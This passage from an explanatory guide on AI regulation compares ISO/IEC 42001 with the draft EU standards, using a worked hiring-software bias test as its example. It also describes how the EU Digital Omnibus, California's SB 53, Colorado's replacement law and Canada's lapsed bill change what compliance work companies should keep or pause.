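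If the company uses the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 now, it assesses risks to its own objectives for AI. It might enter "discrimination claim" in its risk register, estimate the cost at €200,000 and respond with a legal review and insurance, which would protect the company but not help the rejected applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of the system's effects on individuals and society, and a careful company would have noted the problem with employment gaps there. That note is the most valuable part to reuse, but the company may not have measured the effect or decided how much of it is acceptable.

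Working from ISO/IEC 42001 has advantages because its text has been stable since 2023, certifiers already work with it, and customers outside the EU may ask for the certificate. The original proposal for the European risk-management standard, published by BSI, was to compare ISO/IEC 42001 and a related guide, ISO/IEC 23894, with Article 9 and write text to fill the gaps. A company can do much the same by reading Article 9 beside its own risk register.

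The European draft, prEN 18228, is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", according to DIN's summary of its scope, so a company following it has to start from harm to applicants. The company must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the draft doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable.

Suppose the company makes two versions of each of 1,000 CVs, identical except that one has a two-year gap. Before testing, it decides that the versions with a gap must reach the shortlist at least 95% as often as the others. The software shortlists 300 of the versions without a gap and 240 of those with one, a ratio of 80%, so it fails. The engineers remove the input that measures continuous employment and test again. Now 291 versions with a gap reach the shortlist, 97% as many as without one, so the software passes.

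The definition of severity in prEN 18286, which comes from the risk-management draft, includes the number of people affected and whether the harm can be put right. If 5,000 real applicants a year have such a gap, the original software would have kept about

5,000 × (0.30 − 0.24) = 300

of them off a shortlist. After the correction, the figure is about 45. Few of them would ever find out why, so they could hardly put it right themselves. The company has to decide whether 45 is acceptable, perhaps after adding a human check for borderline applicants, and record who decided and why.

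If the final standard changes the method of rating severity, the company has to redo the rating, but the test results remain valid. The draft's clause numbers are less reliable. A note in prEN 18286 cites clause 8.5 for the results of serious incidents, but 8.5 covers data management and incidents are in 9.5. A compliance mapping that copied this reference would have been wrong even before the text changed.

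A company that waits for citation can write its risk file once, in the final format, and gets the presumption of conformity with it. Delaying the test has no such advantage. Unless the committee changes the planned scope, the standard will not set the figure, and the company will still have to choose and defend its own 95% after citation. During the delay, the uncorrected software would keep about 25 people a month off shortlists.

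Waiting also leaves little room for further delay. If the complete risk file takes 400 hours and one employee can spend 20 hours a week on it, the work takes 20 weeks. An employee who started on 21 April 2027 would finish in early September. If the citation came four months later, the file would be ready in January 2028, after the duty had started to apply.

### The cost of a wrong guess

Suppose 100 of the 400 hours go to identifying risks, 200 to testing and corrections, and 100 to writing up the results. The table uses invented figures to illustrate how the kind of loss differs.

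| Route | Cost if the guess is wrong | What an auditor would find |
|---|---|---|
| International standard | About 340 of the 400 hours still to do, because only the list of risks is partly reusable | A company-wide register where there should be a risk file for each product |
| European draft | About 80 hours of rework, mostly on the write-up | References to clauses that have moved; claims of a presumption based on a draft |
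| Waiting | Up to 400 hours in a rush, and possibly a late product launch | Documents all written in the same few weeks; no test results from the development period |

The last finding is the hardest to fix. Article 17 requires procedures for testing before, during and after development. A company can rewrite a badly organised risk file in a month, but it can't test a version of its software that it no longer has. Inventing the missing test records would be far worse than admitting that they don't exist.

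Companies that mistake ISO/IEC 42001 certification for compliance with the AI Act often show it first in their sales material. If a brochure calls the software "AI Act compliant" because the company has the certificate, the auditor should ask for the risk file for the software's current version. The auditor may also want to check the certificate's scope, which could cover only one office or department.

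A company can legitimately use a draft or an international standard if it says so in its documentation. Under clause 4.4.3 of prEN 18286, a provider can meet a product requirement through cited standards, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solutions. If it uses either of the last two, it must document which requirements cited standards or common specifications do not fully cover, and justify its measures with objective evidence. The risk-management draft counts as one of those other means until the Official Journal cites it. The hiring company's mapping could read "prEN 18228, enquiry draft of May 2026, not cited", followed by the results of the CV test. After citation, the company would compare the draft with the cited version, update the reference and fill any gaps.

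Hiring software rarely faces an outside audit before it goes on sale, because the Act lets its provider carry out the conformity assessment internally. The first outsider to examine the provider's technical file may be an authority following up a complaint. The provider should therefore ask someone who did not write the file to audit it while there is still time to run any missing tests.

A company can take different routes for different requirements. In December 2026, it could adopt EN 18286 for quality management, build its risk file from the draft standard and leave the final forms until citation. For data quality, it can measure errors and missing groups against Article 10 itself, use the Spanish guides as a stopgap, and check the draft standard as soon as the enquiry makes it available. An existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is worth keeping if customers ask for it, but a company concerned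 only with the AI Act has little reason to buy one now.

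## When a rule is postponed, replaced or abandoned

The hiring company can still choose between these routes because lawmakers postponed the high-risk requirements in July 2026. Other companies prepared for a rule that lawmakers then replaced with a narrower one, or that never became law. A company in that position has to decide which work to stop, and the headline about the change is a poor guide.

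### Postponed: the Digital Omnibus on AI

On 10 November 2025, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the Commission's draft would merge several data laws but leave the AI rules as they were. Nine days later, the Commission proposed to postpone the requirements for high-risk AI systems.

Parliament and the Council settled their negotiating positions in March 2026. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), people expected a deal in late April, but negotiators disagreed about AI in products that other safety laws already cover. They reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk requirements were due to apply.

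Even that margin depended on a special clause. EU laws often enter into force on the twentieth day after publication, which would have been 13 August, and the high-risk requirements would have applied for eleven days before the postponement took effect. The European Union shortened the wait to three days because of the Act's "imminent general application".

The content changed a good deal between the Commission's proposal and the published regulation. The table compares the two, using the Council of the EU's comparison of the negotiating texts and *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), in which the law firm Cuatrecasas explains where each change came from.

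| Subject | Proposal, November 2025 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk requirements | Six or twelve months after the Commission confirms that standards and other support are ready; at the latest 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, whatever the state of the standards |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | By 2 February 2027 | By 2 December 2026 |
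| Training staff in AI | No duty on companies | Companies must support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee any level |
| Registering listed systems that the provider considers not high-risk | No duty | Still a duty, with two fewer items to fill in |
| Using sensitive personal data to find bias | Where "necessary" | Where "strictly necessary" |
| Systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | No provision | A ban from 2 December 2026 |

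Lawmakers cut back four of the five kinds of relief that the proposal offered companies. They kept the postponement in full and made it more reliable. Under the Commission's version, the duties for hiring software would have started at the end of April 2027 if a decision on 31 October 2026 had found that enough support was ready. A company that had planned for December 2027, the date it had read in the news, would then have been seven months late.

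### Relying on relief that is still a draft

Suppose a provider needed nine months to build marking into an image generator it already sold. To meet the Commission's proposed date of 2 February 2027, it would have started on 2 May 2026. Five days later the negotiators agreed on 2 December 2026, which put the project two months behind. Parliament had asked for 2 November in its March position, so the provider had good reason to doubt the Commission's date before it set its schedule. Systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 got no extra time.

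Staff training is a worse case, because that duty had applied since February 2025. A company that cancelled its courses when the Commission proposed removing the duty was breaking a law still in force, and the duty later came back in a milder form. The company would have done better to keep the courses and postpone only the exam it had planned to prove that everyone had reached the same level.

A company that prepares for a requirement that is later dropped wastes some money, but if it relies on a promised exemption or delay that is later dropped, it may be in breach with little time to comply. It should therefore want better evidence before relying on such a promise than before starting useful compliance work, and should keep working to the existing deadline until the amendment is in force.

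Summaries of extended deadlines can also mislead. The Council's press release on the final vote describes the extra time for marking as three months, but the regulation gives four. Cooley, a law firm, lists 2 August 2030 as the new deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, but in the regulation that date appears in a paragraph about systems already on the market before the requirements start. A company that first sells its hiring software to a city council in 2028 may therefore not have until 2030.

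### Duties that changed in substance

For most of the requirements for high-risk systems, the amendment changed only the date. The exceptions below are in addition to those in the previous table and to the move of the bias-testing permission to Article 4a.

| Duty | Change | Effect on work already done |
|---|---|---|
| Help for companies that turn a system into a high-risk one (Art. 25) | The original provider's duty now expressly covers known failure modes and technical access for testing; breaches can lead to fines | Supplier contracts need another reading |
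| Classifying safety components (Art. 3(14) and 6) | Functions used only for convenience, efficiency or similar purposes no longer count, unless a failure would endanger people | Some products need a new classification |
| AI in machinery (Annex I) | Requirements will come through the Machinery Regulation, by 2 August 2028 | Tests stay useful; the mapping has to change |
| Overlap with other product laws (Art. 2(13)) | The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where an equivalent law can limit the AI Act's duties | Duplicate paperwork can wait |
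| Plan for monitoring after sale (Art. 72) | Guidance with a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, replaces a compulsory template | A company can keep its own format |
| Technical documentation (Art. 11) | Companies just above the size limit for small firms may also use the simplified form | A full file remains valid |
| Quality management (Art. 63) | Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies may simplify parts of the system, not only the very smallest | A full system remains valid |

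Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new size category as fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

A hiring company that was ready in July 2026 could therefore keep its risk file, error counts, logs and instructions for recruiters. Lewis Silkin (2026) also concludes that the underlying obligations are unchanged and that preparing to meet them takes considerable time.

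The delay also lets some providers avoid the requirements for longer. Under the old date, high-risk software first sold in March 2027 would have had to comply from its first day. Under the new date, its provider has no high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design, unless the software is for public authorities. This could tempt providers to launch early and then leave the product unchanged. If the software ranked some applicants unfairly, a provider might not fix it, because the correction could count as a significant change and trigger the duties.

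The law firm Cooley advises companies, "Do not stand down on compliance planning". Law firms earn money from such planning, so the advice is not neutral, though the unchanged requirements support it. A survey of companies that had finished preparing by July 2026 would be better evidence, because it could show what they kept and what they paid for twice, but no such survey appears to be public.

### Replaced: SB 1047 and SB 53 in California

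SB 1047, a Californian bill on the largest AI models, aimed to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Senator Scott Wiener, which has applied since 1 January 2026.

| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
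|---|---|---|
| Who and what | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety protocol | A written protocol and a means of full shutdown before training; a redacted copy for the public | A published framework that the developer must follow and review every year; no shutdown duty |
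| Testing | Assess the model before use or release; no release if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Assess catastrophic risks as the framework describes and publish a summary at release; no explicit ban on release |
| Audits | An independent audit every year from 2026 | None, but the developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the state's emergency office within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

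A laboratory that had prepared for SB 1047 could reuse its protocol, its tests for dangerous capabilities and its incident procedure under SB 53, though it would have had to change the recipient and deadline for incident reports. SB 53 did not require yearly audits, so a contract for them no longer served a legal purpose. A version of the bill from the summer of 2025 would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. SB 53 also did not require a shutdown mechanism, though a laboratory has obvious reasons of its own to be able to switch off a model.

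Newsom's veto message was a poor guide to the next law. He objected that SB 1047 covered models based on their size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones. SB 53 nevertheless kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A developer of small specialised models that acted on the message would have prepared for duties that SB 53 did not impose. The expert report that Newsom then commissioned, published in June 2025, was a better guide. It recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which are in SB 53. The experts also favoured outside assessment, but the law only requires developers to describe any they use.

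Laboratories seem to have kept writing safety policies after the veto, since METR's count of these policies continued to grow. The developers' promise in Seoul is a likelier cause of that growth than the vetoed California bill. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it argued that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. This may also explain why the parts that went beyond existing practice, such as compulsory audits, were harder to keep. No laboratory appears to have published an account of what it built specifically for SB 1047, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that work was dropped.

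### Replaced before it applied: Colorado's AI law

Colorado's 2024 law is closer to the hiring company's situation, because it covered AI used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Legislators moved its start date from February 2026 to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The 2024 law will therefore never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

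Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the differences between the repealed act and its replacement, and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives the new duties in full.

| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | A duty of care for developers and deployers | No separate duty; the state's anti-discrimination law still applies |
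| Risk management and impact assessments | Required of deployers | Dropped |
| Notices to the attorney general | Required after discovering discrimination | Dropped |
| Information from developer to deployer | Extensive documentation | Intended and harmful uses, types of training data, known limits, and instructions for monitoring and human review |
| Notice to the person affected | Required | Required before use, with an explanation within 30 days of an unfavourable decision |
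| Correction and human review | Required, with exceptions | Required on request, with review only as far as "commercially reasonable" |
| Records | Required | At least three years |

The test for which tools are covered changed too. The new law covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, and names ranking and scoring as ways of doing so, so it covers the hiring company's ranking software. It probably doesn't cover a tool that only converts CVs into a standard layout, because it excludes tools that merely organise information for human review. It also excludes a recruiter's spreadsheet that requires human analysis and uses no machine learning. The borderline products are much the same as under the AI Act, so a company that had already written down how each of its tools affects a decision could quickly work out which ones the new law covers.

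An employer that had prepared for the 2024 law no longer needed its yearly impact assessments, but it could still use the facts in them to explain the software's role to a rejected applicant. Its trained reviewers also remained useful, because the new law requires a reviewer to have the authority to change the decision, look at the primary evidence and not simply accept the software's output. A company that had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to comply with Colorado's law benefited less from its preparation, because the 2024 law named that standard as a benchmark for risk management, which the new law does not require.

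Bias tests also remained legally useful. If a rejected applicant sues for discrimination, the court divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. A developer that documented its tests and warned against using the software for nursing jobs is in a better position than one that stopped testing in May.

Proskauer's *Colorado's AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026) advised employers to redirect their planning to the new law, but its details were still in draft that autumn. The attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by 1 January 2027, the day the duties start. His department issued an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making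 Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. At the hearing, the privacy group EPIC argued for stronger rules. With pressure from both sides, companies had little basis for predicting the final wording.

Enforcement is also uncertain because the AI developer xAI challenged the 2024 law in federal court in April 2026, and the attorney general agreed to hold off enforcing it. The court's order, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, also covers any replacement passed in that session. It protects companies from enforcement over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended. The attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

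If the order still stands on 1 January, the duties will bind companies but nobody will be able to enforce them yet, because the law doesn't let individuals sue over a breach. Once enforcement begins, a company will normally have 60 days to correct any violation that can be corrected. The hiring company can therefore wait for the final rules before settling the exact layout of its notices. It should have the notices, reviewers and record-keeping ready for January, since a ruling could end the protection from enforcement within two weeks.

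### Abandoned: Canada's bill and its voluntary code

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. It would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, monitor them, keep records and publish a plain description of each. The bill left the meaning of "high-impact" to later regulations. In late 2023 the responsible minister proposed a list of uses that included hiring, but Parliament never adopted it. The bill lapsed on 6 January 2025, when prorogation ended the parliamentary session.

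Companies had little exact wording to implement, which limited the work they wasted. A hiring company that had begun assessing its software for bias in 2023 could still use that work, even though the expected legal requirement never took effect. A company that had designed a form for reporting to the proposed Canadian AI commissioner could no longer use it.

The government had meanwhile published a voluntary code for advanced generative AI in September 2023, to cover the years until the act applied. Signatories promised, among other things, to assess risks, test their systems against attack, describe their training data and monitor systems after release. BlackBerry, Cohere and Telus were among the first to sign. The code contained no penalties and did not require signatories to publish regular reports on their compliance.

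The code continued after the bill lapsed in January 2025. In March, the government published a guide to implementing the code and announced new signatories, including the bank CIBC and the chip maker Intel. Some earlier signatories also continued related work. Cohere published a safety framework for its models in February 2025, and Cohere and IBM later signed the EU's Code of Practice.

None of this shows that the Canadian code caused the work. Cohere had also made the Seoul promise and sells its models in Europe, so it may have had other reasons to do it. New signatures show only that companies still found it worthwhile to be on the list. No systematic comparison of the other signatories' practices before and after January 2025 appears to exist, so any of them could have stopped testing after the bill lapsed without outsiders noticing.

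Companies in Canada also had other laws to follow. Since September 2023, Quebec has required organisations to tell people about decisions based exclusively on automated processing and to explain those decisions on request. Since January 2026, Ontario has required larger employers to disclose in public job advertisements any use of AI to screen applicants. A company that had described how its hiring software ranks applicants could reuse the description in both provinces. The federal banking regulator's guideline on models, including AI models, takes effect in May 2027.

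### What kept the work alive

| Case | Another legal duty | The company's own reasons | Customers | Insurers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk requirements | Strong: nearly the same duties start later | Likely, but not measured | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |
| SB 1047 | Strong from August 2025, through EU law and then SB 53 | Strong: published policies multiplied after the veto | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |
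| Colorado's 2024 law | Strong for notices and human review; weaker for risk management | Likely, but not measured | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |
| Canada's bill | Strong for some sectors and provinces | Some evidence, from a few large developers | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |

A requirement in another law is the best-documented reason for keeping work after a rule changes, partly because laws, unlike companies' motives, are public. This reason applies only to the work that the other law requires. California's developers, for example, had to keep their incident procedures, but no California law required them to hire an auditor.

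Customers probably matter more than the table can show. An employer that must explain a rejection needs information from its software supplier, and can require it by contract whether or not a statute does. Such contracts are rarely public, but a company can check its own, so this is the easiest gap in the evidence for it to fill.

There is less reason to expect insurers to keep compliance work going after a law is dropped. An insurer could require bias tests before covering a company against discrimination claims, and the company would then have to continue them without the law. But since January 2026, standard American policy forms have let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An insurer that uses this exclusion gives the company a financial reason to avoid harm but doesn't require it to maintain any particular practices.

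The Canadian evidence comes mostly from large developers with international customers, and the Californian evidence entirely from leading laboratories. Small companies that sell in one place face fewer overlapping laws and have less public reputation to protect, so they may well have stopped more of their compliance work. Hardly any of the public evidence covers them.

### What to do on the day a rule is delayed

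The company should first check whether the delay is already law. If it is not, the company should pause only work that it could still finish by the original deadline if the delay failed. On 27 July 2026 the delay was law, so the hiring company could sort its work as follows.

| Work | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bias tests, error checks and monitoring of software in use | Keep running | The software already affects applicants |
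| Logs and human review of borderline cases | Keep running | The company can't recreate missing records later |
| Handling of complaints and incidents | Keep running | Other laws and customers' contracts may require it |
| Test report for the current version | Finish | The team still has the version and remembers the choices it made |
| Questions to the supplier of the language model | Finish | The supplier's own duties have applied since 2025 |
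| Written assessment of why the CV converter is not high-risk | Finish | The duty survived, and the assessment is short |
| Compliance mapping | Correct now | Article 10(5) no longer exists and the dates are wrong |
| Final forms, declaration of conformity and registration | Pause | They protect nobody before the deadline and may need updating |
| Work that depends on an expected template | Pause | The template may change or become voluntary |

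Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) also recommends that the checklist still include assessments of systems that are not high-risk. It suggests using the extra time for supplier checks, incident reporting routes and clear responsibility for each system. Those tasks involve other people, who may take months to answer, so pausing them would be unwise.

Each paused item needs a named person and a restart date, which is 1 June 2027 for the six-month conformity file. The company should also review paused items whenever a relevant standard or guideline appears. The person who stops the work should spend an hour writing down what is finished, what is missing and which version of the law the file follows. Without that note, a new employee in 2027 may have to start again.

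The company should then tell everyone who relied on the old date. Sales staff may have promised customers a declaration of conformity by August 2026, and an outside adviser may have reserved two weeks in July. A customer may still want the test results on the original date even if it no longer needs the declaration, so the company should ask before changing a delivery date.

The company should decide on the budget the same day, because a finance department can easily treat a 16-month delay as a saving. Suppose the company had set aside €150,000: €60,000 for ongoing tests and records, €20,000 for tasks it is about to finish and €70,000 for the paused forms. It should release the first two amounts, €80,000 in total, as planned and move the €70,000 to 2027. If it cuts the whole €150,000, it also stops the tests and may have to pay more later to rebuild the team.

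If a rule has lapsed, the company may never again need a form it has paused. It can schedule a review in six months and then archive the form. The tests continue as long as the software affects people.
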